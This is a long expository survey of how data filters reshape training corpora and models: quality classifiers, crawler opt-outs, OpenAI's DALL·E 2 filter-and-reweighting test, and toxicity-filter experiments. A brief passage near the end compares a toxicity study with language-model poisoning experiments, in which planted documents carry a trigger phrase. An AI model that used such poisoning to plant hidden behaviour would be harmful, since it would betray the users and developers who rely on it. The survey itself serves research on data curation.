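Developers can prevent shifts between topics by setting a separate quality threshold for each topic. They decide how many tokens each topic and format should supply, then take the best-scoring pages within each until they reach that number. Olmo 3's developers similarly ranked pages within each topic. In the WebOrganizer experiments, adding a mix designed for both benchmarks raised the average from 54.2 to 56.2 with FineWeb-Edu's scores and from 55.1 to 56.1 with DCLM-fasttext's.

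The same method could keep every topic at its original share, but it would not control which pages are chosen within a topic, and most of the change in perplexity came from that choice.

### Whose writing scores well

Because quality classifiers learn from examples that somebody chose, they can favour some writers over others. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter rated articles as high quality more often if they came from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

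Lucy and colleagues (2024) extended the question to the wider web in *AboutMe*. According to Wettig and colleagues, the study used website creators' descriptions of themselves to measure how quality filters amplify or suppress text on different topics and from different regions and occupations.

Newer filters also change the share of personal writing. FineWeb-Edu reduced personal blogs from 22.9% to 16.2% of tokens and cut pages where people introduce themselves from 1.1% to 0.2%. DCLM-fasttext cut these introductions to 0.4% but raised personal blogs to 26.0%.

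A page's style can affect its quality score even when the information stays the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones.

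All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher average scores. FineWeb-Edu's mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the other two means rose by about 0.4. According to the paper's abstract, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reverse its decision for about 7% of pages, admitting text it had rejected, but the results section gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for one of the other classifiers.

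In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 domains, rewriting raised the average score in every domain.

Some of the increase may be justified, because a rewrite can make a page clearer and remove clutter. The classifiers also read at most 512 tokens, so a shorter version could fit more useful material within that limit. The experiment does not separate these effects from the effect of Wikipedia's style itself.

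The researchers also asked people to rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. People's scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a language model given the same instructions. The classifier learns from such a model's ratings, so some of its mistakes probably come from those ratings. But the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

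Quality filters could shift themes because communities differ in how they write. If one group discusses an illness in encyclopedia articles and another in personal stories, a filter that favors the encyclopedic style will change which experiences of the illness remain in the data. The rewriting experiment makes this effect plausible but did not measure it.

### Benchmark questions and machine-written text

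Quality filters can also amplify the tests that developers use to judge them. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web pages. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and ten from GPQA (difficult science questions). The team then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers.

The DCLM classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in its top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, such questions would become about 20 times as common, the largest increase possible at that cutoff. The WebOrganizer study kept 15% of the text, which would limit the increase to a factor of about 6.7.

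FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the benchmark questions consistently high, but the Gaperon team's classifier did not noticeably favour them. The Gaperon classifier was trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, while the DCLM classifier was trained on chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations, which often consist of a short question and a direct answer. There is therefore good evidence that some quality classifiers amplify benchmark text, but not all of them do.

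The test scored each question as a separate document, but leaked questions on the web often appear inside longer pages, which might score differently. The sample of thirty-five items is also small.

Godey and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect in real training data. They found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in the data for OLMo 2, whose developers used the DCLM classifier. They found 1% in the data for the first OLMo, whose developers used a different classifier. The higher percentage is consistent with the effect, but this comparison cannot show how much the filter contributed, because the two corpora differ in other ways. Some matches are also meaningless because the question is a stock phrase such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

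The evidence that these leaks improved scores is weaker. OLMo 2's seven-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in its training data than on the rest. However, Mistral 7B and one of the Gaperon models, which were trained on different data, had gaps of 5.4 and 6.5 points between the same two sets of questions. The matched questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into many corpora.

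Much heavier exposure to benchmark test sets affects scores. When the Gaperon team deliberately continued training an eight-billion-parameter model on a mix that included such test sets, its MMLU score rose from 52 to 65.

Quality filters may also favour machine-written text. DCLM-fasttext was trained to recognise text resembling GPT-4 conversations, so other text with the same phrasing and structure should score well. In the Wikipedia-style experiment, a language model wrote all the rewritten pages, and scores rose under all three classifiers.

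Neither result isolates the effect of machine authorship. Human answers can resemble GPT-4's, and a person who rewrote the pages in the style of Wikipedia might have raised their scores just as much. A better test would compare human and machine versions of the same content in the same style. If filters do prefer machine-written text, the preference would matter more each year as such text accumulates on the web, because each new corpus would contain a larger share of earlier models' phrasing and opinions.

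### Public-domain text and dated attitudes

Developers can avoid copyright disputes by training only on text that nobody owns. Since copyright lasts for decades, this favours old books and newspapers, such as the 18th- and 19th-century texts that dominate Common Corpus, a large public-domain collection.

Arnett and colleagues had a language model rate two million passages from 13 parts of this collection, in nine languages. The model scored each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A score of 1 meant the text implied a biased belief, and 3 meant it openly promoted hatred, exclusion or violence. The instructions focused on attitudes rather than offensive words.

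In every part of the collection, at most 3% of passages received the highest score. Apart from violence, each kind of bias generally appeared in fewer than 5% of passages at any level. The team deliberately set a high bar for toxicity and checked the ratings against only a small number of human ratings. To find out whether old text is more hostile than the modern web, an auditor would have to rate both with the same instructions.

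A toxicity scale also does not measure much of what makes old text different. A polite medical handbook from 1880 can still recommend useless treatments, and a novel can treat it as natural that women do not work as doctors. Restricting a corpus to the public domain makes such assumptions more common because it removes almost all the later text that contradicts them.

Arnett and colleagues propose adding a content warning to mildly biased passages and rewriting the most biased ones. Rewriting keeps their subject matter in the corpus, but it introduces machine-written text and may change the historical record.

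### Which sites block AI crawlers

Owners of newer text can ask AI developers not to use it. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers a website does not want to admit. Compliance is voluntary, but EU law lets rightholders opt their work out of data mining with a machine-readable notice, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these opt-outs.

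In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million websites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Default settings chosen by web platforms and hosting companies, rather than by the sites' owners, accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones.

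Shoptet, a platform for online shops, is one source of these defaults. Removing every site that opts out could make text from shops less common in Czech and Slovak training data because of one company's template. A change to that template could reverse the effect without any shop owner noticing.

Counting restricted sites understates how much text is lost, because the sites that supply the most text are restricted more often. Lawenda cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues (2024), which found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 web domains that supplied the most tokens to three training corpora, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same corpora.

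Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler never enter its archive, so an audit that compares the archive before and after filtering would not detect their absence. Lawenda compared the archive's list with a random sample from the Slovak registry and estimated that the list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

#### Reputable news and misinformation

News organisations are especially likely to block AI crawlers, while misinformation sites rarely do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

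The gap had grown quickly since September 2023, when 23% of reputable sites and 4.6% of misinformation sites had such a rule. In May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 3.1% of misinformation sites. If all the sites were the same size and the crawler obeyed their rules, these rates would nearly double the ratio of misinformation to reputable news in newly collected text.

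Obeying publishers' crawler restrictions could also shift the political balance of training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets and found that 34.2% barred GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. The figure was 19.6% for left-leaning outlets and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. If all outlets were the same size, obeying these rules would raise the ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning news by about 19%.

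Websites can block crawlers by refusing to send pages, as well as through robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. For another Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The difference in access between reputable and misinformation sites is therefore smaller than one would expect based on their robots.txt files, at least for some crawlers.

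Common Crawl follows the rules in force when it visits a page, so its archive still holds older articles from sites that later blocked it. The imbalance should be greatest for recent events, because the archive lacks articles that reputable sites published after blocking the crawler.

### What opt-outs do to a corpus and its models

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training data, but in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the general effect of opt-outs on both a corpus and models. They removed from the FineWeb-Edu dataset all text from sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages collected before the ban.

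This cut the dataset's tokens by 8%. News, science and medical sites lost the most documents. The team used the WebOrganizer classifiers to compare topics and formats and found little change overall. News articles and science became slightly less common, and personal blogs became slightly more common.

Removing 8% of a corpus can raise an untouched theme's share by at most 8.7%, though shares within narrow subjects could change more. The WebOrganizer labels also do not separate reliable news from misinformation, so the comparison cannot test for the imbalance that the robots.txt studies suggest.

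Republished articles further weaken the effect of opt-outs. The share of documents containing a passage of at least 50 words or tokens that matched text from the *New York Times* website was 0.354% before the removal and still 0.267% afterwards. In a manual check, many of the remaining matches were copies on other sites.

Fan and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on all the text averaged 42.5 and the one trained without the opted-out text averaged 42.8. Removing another 1,158 news publishers, which supplied about 4% of the remaining tokens, gave an average of 42.6. Removing the news sites did not lower scores even on questions about recent changes and political claims.

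Opt-outs did reduce some specialised knowledge. The model trained without the opted-out text did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on claims that people had altered to mislead language models. In separate experiments that continued a model's training, leaving out text from major medical sites that had opted out noticeably reduced the model's medical knowledge.

Of these results, the weaker performance on altered claims is the most relevant to the worry about misinformation. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models resist false claims. But their experiment removed science and medical sites along with news, so it does not show that the loss of news alone caused the weakness. It also tested whether models could judge claims, not whether they repeated false ones unprompted.

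Some developers already apply opt-outs retroactively to the training data of models they release. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual models, describes removing text from any site that currently blocks popular AI crawlers, regardless of when the page was collected. This removed a larger proportion of the English text than of the text in other languages, so a rule meant to respect website owners also reduced English's share of the data.

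## A paired test on image models

Most audits of filters only count what the filters remove. In 2022, while preparing the image generator DALL·E 2 for release, OpenAI also tested how its filters affected a trained model. DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and OpenAI wanted to remove sexual and graphically violent ones before training. For the test, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data.

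The filtered model generated less explicit material when prompted for it, as intended, but filtering also changed its response to the harmless prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered model generated more images of men than of women, while the filtered model generated images of almost only men.

However, OpenAI described only one pair of models and did not publish counts of the images. Chance can matter in such comparisons. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues reported that the average share of unsafe outputs ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% across five image models trained on the same data with only the random seed changed.

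### Why the filters removed more women

The filters examined only the images, so OpenAI could use the captions as a separate measure of what had changed. The filters removed about 5% of all images, but the frequency of the word "woman" in captions fell by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5% (0.86/0.94 ≈ 0.915). Renormalisation alone could not have caused this, because it leaves such ratios unchanged.

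OpenAI suspected two causes. Even if the data contained equal numbers of women and men, it may have shown women more often in sexualised images, so an accurate filter would still remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have mistaken harmless pictures of women for sexual ones.

OpenAI did not measure how much each cause contributed, but classifier errors could have contributed substantially, since most of the images the filters removed did not violate its content policy. The company had set the filters to catch nearly all the bad images, accepting many false alarms, because it reasoned that adding something to a model later is easier than removing what it has already learned.

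The change in captions looks too small to explain the change in the drawings. If the unfiltered model had drawn 25 women in every 100 CEOs, an 8.5% fall in the ratio of women to men would have left about 23. Either the filters removed a far larger proportion of the images from which the model learned what a CEO looks like, or the model amplified the shift, or the sample of drawings was misleading.

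### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI then tried to undo the shift without putting the removed images back. In its toy example, filtering changes an even split of cat and dog photos to two cats for every dog, and doubling the training loss on each dog photo restores the balance.

That works if somebody already knows that dogs are the problem. To find the weights automatically, OpenAI adapted a method from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. Let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of an image *x* in the unfiltered data and *q*(*x*) its frequency in the filtered data. If each filtered image has the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), the average penalty over the filtered data becomes the average over the unfiltered data:

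Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · penalty(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · penalty(*x*)

Nobody can calculate these frequencies for individual photographs, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The developer draws equal numbers of images from the two datasets and trains the classifier to predict which dataset each came from. By Bayes' rule, the ideal prediction is:

P(unfiltered | *x*) = *p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*))

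The probability of the filtered dataset is *q*(*x*) over the same sum. Dividing one by the other cancels the sum and gives the weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Auditors can use the same kind of classifier in reverse to estimate amplification.

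#### Why a perfect classifier would be useless

The derivation assumes that every image in the unfiltered data could also appear in the filtered data. Choi and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, because they had in mind two collections with the same kinds of image in different proportions. A filter violates the assumption because *q*(*x*) is zero for a removed image, and no weight can restore the image.

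The ratio is the same for every kept image, so it carries no information about what the filter did. If the filter removes a fraction *R* of the dataset, the frequency of each kept image rises from *p*(*x*) to *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/(1 − *R*), and the true weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is always 1 − *R*. With 5% of images removed, a perfect classifier would give every kept image a weight of 0.95. Multiplying all the penalties by the same number doesn't change the balance between women and men that the filter produced.

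The classifier has to be too weak to work out which individual images the filter would reject. If it can recognise only a broad category with removal rate *r*, it compares the category's share before and after filtering, and the weight becomes (1 − *R*)/(1 − *r*). This is the inverse of the category's amplification factor. In the toy example, *R* is 62.5%:

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 50% | 50% |
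| Removal rate | 50% | 75% |
| Share after filtering | 67% | 33% |
| Weight from a perfect classifier | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Share with those weights | 67% | 33% |
| Weight from a classifier that sees only the species | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Share with those weights | 50% | 50% |

OpenAI therefore used a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on top of a small version of CLIP. CLIP is a model that represents images and captions as lists of numbers that can be compared with each other.

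#### How well the repair worked

When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its images became much closer to the unfiltered model's on the examples that had looked biased. The company also counted the caption keywords again, multiplying each occurrence by the weight of its image. The changes in frequency for "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%, in opposite directions.

OpenAI's post swaps the two words when it gives these figures. It lists reductions of 1% and −1% for "man" and "woman", in that order, but gives their earlier values as 14% and 6%, which belonged to "woman" and "man". Most likely, "woman" ended up 1% less common than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1% more common. Either way, most of the gap between the two words was gone. The weights came only from images, so the captions were a fair test of them. Results also improved for most of the other keywords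 OpenAI checked.

However, reweighting can work against the filter. By the formula above, if a filter removes 5% of a dataset, a category with a weight of 4 has lost about 76% of its images. Each remaining image then counts four times, including any explicit images that the filter missed. OpenAI did not report whether the reweighted model generated more explicit images. OpenAI also aimed only to match the unfiltered model, which already depicted CEOs as men more often than as women.

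### Amplification or mismatched captions

A model can seem to exaggerate its training data when the comparison is at fault. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data was public. For 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women in training images whose captions named the occupation with the percentage in generated images. Their measure of amplification is the distance from an even split after generation minus the distance before:

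amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

Women made up 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an apparent amplification of 15 points. However, many training captions included gender words, while the prompts did not. Captions tend to include gender when it is unexpected: 68% of those for female mechanics had a gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among the training images of engineers with no gender words in their captions, women made up 10%, the same as in the model's output.

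Average amplification shrank as the captions and prompts became more alike:

| Training captions and prompts compared | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

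The last figure understates the amplification, because a caption that includes "female" specifies the gender to draw. Using only captions without gender words as prompts left an amplification of 2.05 points, so most of the original 12.57 points still came from the mismatch between prompts and captions.

This problem cannot by itself explain the difference between OpenAI's two models, because both received the same prompt. It may explain why the keyword counts predicted such a small change. Those counts covered every caption containing "woman". But the images a model generates for "a ceo" probably depend most on training images with similarly bare captions, and the filters may have removed those at a different rate. To find out, OpenAI would have had to count the women and men in pictures of CEOs before and after filtering.

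A single prompt is also an unreliable measure. In the tests by Seshadri and colleagues, women made up 9.4% of the results for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and 65.1% for "a photo of an attorney at work".

### Later filters and audits

For its next image generator, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The company said it did this to have more training data and to reduce the model's bias against generating women.

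By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked White, female and young. We would expect more women if the filters removed fewer images of them than before, but OpenAI published no matched comparison and described the biases as similar to DALL·E 2's.

Filters that don't target sex or violence can shift the same balance. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a filter that uses CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image and keeps the best 30%. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's CommonPool, a public collection for research on filtering. Among about 11,000 images with a single detected face, those that software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, so the share labelled female fell from 41.3% to 37.9%.

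The filter also removed captions with LGBTQ+ terms more often than captions with other identity words, and it favoured English text and Western websites. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already scarce lost the most.

Not all of their results fit that description. When they used CLIP to group the faces by race, White faces made up two-thirds of the sample but passed the filter less often than Latino or Black faces. The labels are uncertain because software inferred them from appearance. The team also did not train a model on the filtered data.

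Good evidence suggests that such imbalances reach models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender of about 200 million people in a dataset created partly with a CLIP filter. They then measured how often each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", appeared with pictures of only women rather than only men. A linear fit to these proportions explained roughly 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on this or similar data. This is a correlation across words, and they did not retrain a model on altered data.

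#### Two paired tests from 2026

For the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues trained two early versions of an image generator, one of them on data that had passed an extra filter. The filter set limits on properties such as size, brightness, colour saturation and watermarks, and kept 43% of 1.18 billion images. None of its rules concerned writing, but the filtered model's score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. The two models scored almost the same on one general benchmark, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the loss. Xu and colleagues dropped the filter.

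Friedrich and colleagues varied the share of unsafe images in the training data from 0% to 9.6%. They tested each model with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to elicit unsafe images. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 26.4%. On the harmless prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data.

At a fixed training length, the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the dataset held 7.9 million images, and 26.2% were when it held one million. The model with the smaller dataset was also trained on each image about eight times as often. To separate the effect of this repetition from that of share, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long with the share fixed at 0.6%. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. In the poisoning experiments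 on language models, the number of planted documents mattered more than their share, but the trigger phrase appeared only in those documents, whereas many of the words paired with unsafe images are also paired with safe ones.

Removing the unsafe images did not lower any of the three standard quality scores. Those scores would not show a change in who appears in the pictures, and the study did not measure such a change, so it does not repeat OpenAI's test with the prompt "a ceo".

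### What carries over to text

Language models also match the proportions of their training data, so a filter that removes more text about female executives than male ones should make "he" more likely after "The CEO said that". The reweighting formula also works for documents, and a perfect classifier would be as useless there as it is for images.

The side effect may be harder to see in text. A picture of a CEO usually shows an apparent gender, but a language model can write a page about a CEO without mentioning gender. Text also has no captions to use as a separate measure, so an auditor often has to search the same words that the filter processed. Linking names to a database, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did, partly solves this problem. In their benchmark, the word list used for C4 lowered the ratio of women to men by about 2%, compared with 8.5% for OpenAI's image filters, so the size of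 the shift in images does not reliably predict its size in text.

Reweighting is also less practical after a strict quality filter. For example, restoring fashion to its original share after FineWeb-Edu's filtering would take a weight of about 8, which is like training on the few surviving pages eight times. It would also bring back a topic that the filter was meant to reduce.

Training after the main run could weaken the effect in both kinds of model. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their image models further on a small set of safe pictures, the gap between the models with the least and the most unsafe data narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points. Tice and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered language models largely disappeared after post-training, although they had added positive stories about AI to the data for both models.

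## Language models trained with and without toxic text

Since 2021, several teams have tested toxicity filters by training some language models on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. They usually measured how often each model produced toxic text and how well it recognised it, but rarely checked whether anything else had become more prominent in the models' output.

### Early detoxification experiments

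Some early warnings about side effects came from methods that leave the pretraining data alone. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early text generator, less toxic:

- training the finished model further on non-toxic comments;
- adjusting its internal state as it writes, guided by a toxicity classifier;
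- combining its predictions with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text;
- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic one.

Only the extra training resembles a data filter, and even that acts after pretraining.

All four methods reduced toxicity, but the three that change the model's predictions also made it worse at predicting harmless tweets. Predictions worsened most for tweets in African American English and tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Adjusting the internal state multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models' text was more off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

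Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Annotators often mistake African American English for abuse, and much real abuse targets minorities, so text by or about minorities gets the toxic label unusually often. A data filter trained on the same labels would have the same problem.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues compared filtering the pretraining data with two methods that act while the model generates text. To filter the data, they scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the rest. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

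The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic. The last two columns give the average penalty per token, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Penalty on least toxic text | Penalty on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
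| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Human raters confirmed that filtering made the models less toxic. Filtering also made them worse at predicting text, mostly toxic text, where the decline was large. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted text overall about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third of the parameters.

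The filter with a limit of 0.1 also provides a small test of amplification. It kept only documents that scored up to 0.1, the same range as the "least toxic" column. These documents already made up 57% of the unfiltered corpus, and filtering raised their share to 100%, so the model trained on roughly 1.75 times as many of them. It still predicted them no better than the unfiltered model did.

The filters also affected groups unequally. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened predictions about women more. Among ethnic groups, the model had predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, and those predictions worsened the most. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. This fits the corpus audits, in which toxicity filters removed a disproportionate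 amount of text in African American English.

One result looks like amplification, but false alarms may explain some of it. Among outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 4.1% of the unfiltered model's contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's. For "muslim", the figures were 3.9% and 11.7%. Filtering had removed much of the other toxic output, so false alarms about identity words would make up more of what remained. When a team member read 50 of these outputs, 34% were toxic, 32% were false alarms and the rest were unclear.

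The share of flagged outputs mentioning "gay" rose about sevenfold, so the number of such outputs also rose unless the total number of flagged outputs fell by more than a factor of about seven. The published toxicity rates count prompts rather than outputs, so they don't show whether the number rose.

### Producing toxic text and recognising it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. They started from two corpora: C4 without its blocklist, and the Pile, which combines web pages with books, code, research papers and other sources.

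They filtered the text with Perspective API at five thresholds. They also tried C4's blocklist and an inverse filter that removes the *least* toxic text. To measure toxic generation, they gave each model toxic prompts, harmless prompts, and prompts about gender, race and religion, then scored the continuations with Perspective API. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on three datasets of labelled toxic and harmless text and tested it on new examples.

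The table shows the results for C4. Changes are relative to the model trained on all the text.

| Filter | Text kept | Change in toxic generation | Change in toxicity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse: removes scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Removes scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
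| Removes scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Removes scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| C4's blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Stricter filters made the models produce less toxic text but also recognise it less well. The same trade-off appeared on the Pile, where the strictest filter lowered toxic generation by 31.1% and recognition by 2.7%. Fine-tuning every model on thousands of labelled examples after pretraining did not make up for the missing text.

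Filtering reduced the models' ability to identify toxic text more on some tests than on others. Under the strictest C4 filter, scores on the hardest part of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples of hate speech, fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on ToxiGen, which covers subtle hostility towards minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the output, so the models may have learned to avoid what this classifier flags rather than what people find toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, human raters considered most of the outputs with high toxicity scores non-toxic. The raters also found that toxicity had dropped, so the direction of the result is credible, but the exact percentages are less so.

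Toxicity filtering also lowered average scores on question-answering tests, by 2.7% under the strictest filter. Longpre and colleagues point out that this may be because filtering left less text to train on. To test this, they would have needed to train another model on C4 with the same amount of text removed at random.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) show how useful such a control can be. In one experiment, they balanced a small corpus by adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences. Both changes reduced performance by the same amount, but random duplication reduced bias only slightly. The extra text therefore caused the drop in performance, but most of the fall in bias came from the balancing.

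#### When the least toxic text goes

The inverse filter comes closest to a direct test of renormalisation in a language model. It removed about 8% of C4 but none of the more toxic text, so that text's share of the data rose by about 8.5% (a factor of 1/0.922). This increased toxic generation by 15.6%.

The size of the effect is uncertain because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each filter. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, for example, the rate of toxic continuations rose from 3.9% to 4.8%, but the confidence intervals overlap. The filter could also have caused toxic generation to rise faster than the share of toxic text. If it removed the most harmless ways of continuing a given sentence, the balance of toxic and harmless text in that context would have shifted by more than 8.5%.

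The same model was the best at recognising toxicity, and it scored 1.7% higher than the unfiltered model on question answering. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend inverse filters to developers who want a model for moderating content.

Removing a source can have a similar effect. When the team left Wikipedia out of the Pile, which removed about 2% of the text, toxic generation rose by 4.2%. It fell by 6.2% when they left out the books, which contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources.

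#### Quality filters made models more toxic

The quality filter in these experiments kept text that resembled Wikipedia, books and selected websites. On C4, its mildest setting removed 9% of the text and raised average question-answering scores by 2.5%. Models trained with stricter settings, which removed 16% to 54% of the text, still scored higher on average than the model trained on unfiltered text. Three of the four settings improved toxicity recognition, by up to 1.8%. According to one caption in the paper, recognition fell, but the reported figures and the main text show that it rose.

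Toxic generation rose by 7% to 11%, possibly through unintended amplification. Books in the Pile score highly for quality and also contain a lot of strong language, so a filter that favours book-like writing could raise the share of such language.

Two other findings weaken that explanation. Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between text with high and low quality scores, and an inverse quality filter, which removed the *best* text, also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. A change in the share of toxic text would not normally raise toxic generation both when the worst text is removed and when the best text is removed.

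Some of the increase may also be noise. The paper reports two different sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4, one alongside the toxicity-filter results and one alongside the quality-filter results. The quality filters would have raised toxic generation by only about 3% to 6% if compared with the baseline from the toxicity experiments.

The quality filter's effects on particular subjects were also hard to predict from the average quality of each source. The classifier rated academic and biomedical writing among the lowest in quality, but removing low-scoring text improved answers to academic and biomedical questions the most, by about 6% at the mildest setting. The classifier rated books among the highest, yet every setting made answers to questions about books worse.

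### Why lost recognition is not amplification

Filtering out toxic text can make a model worse at recognising toxicity, and it can also amplify themes in the text that remains. Reweighting can correct the balance among the remaining themes, but a model that has seen too little toxic text needs more examples of it.

When a model recognises abuse poorly, its behaviour can still look like the result of amplification. If it has read almost no abusive text, it may not notice that a user's request is abusive and may help with it. The developer then sees more harmful output after removing harmful text, but cannot tell from the output alone whether the model failed to recognise the request or learned from hostile text that became a larger share of the training data. The same ambiguity arises when developers remove writing about AI systems that misbehave.

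Earlier experiments on verb forms suggested that whether a model learns a form depends more on the number of examples it sees, while which form it prefers depends more on the ratio of those examples to competing ones. If toxicity works the same way, a model's ability to recognize toxic text should depend mainly on how many toxic examples it has seen, and its tendency to generate toxic text should depend mainly on how common those examples are compared with harmless alternatives. The toxicity experiments do not separate these effects, because their filters changed the number and the ratio of toxic examples at the same time.

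### Adding toxic text back

If filtering weakens a model's grasp of toxicity, adding toxic text might make the model easier to control later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with one-billion-parameter models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of text from C4 constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive discussions, so that it made up from 0% to 25% of the corpus. They trained two models at each level, using different random seeds.

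#### How a model represents toxicity

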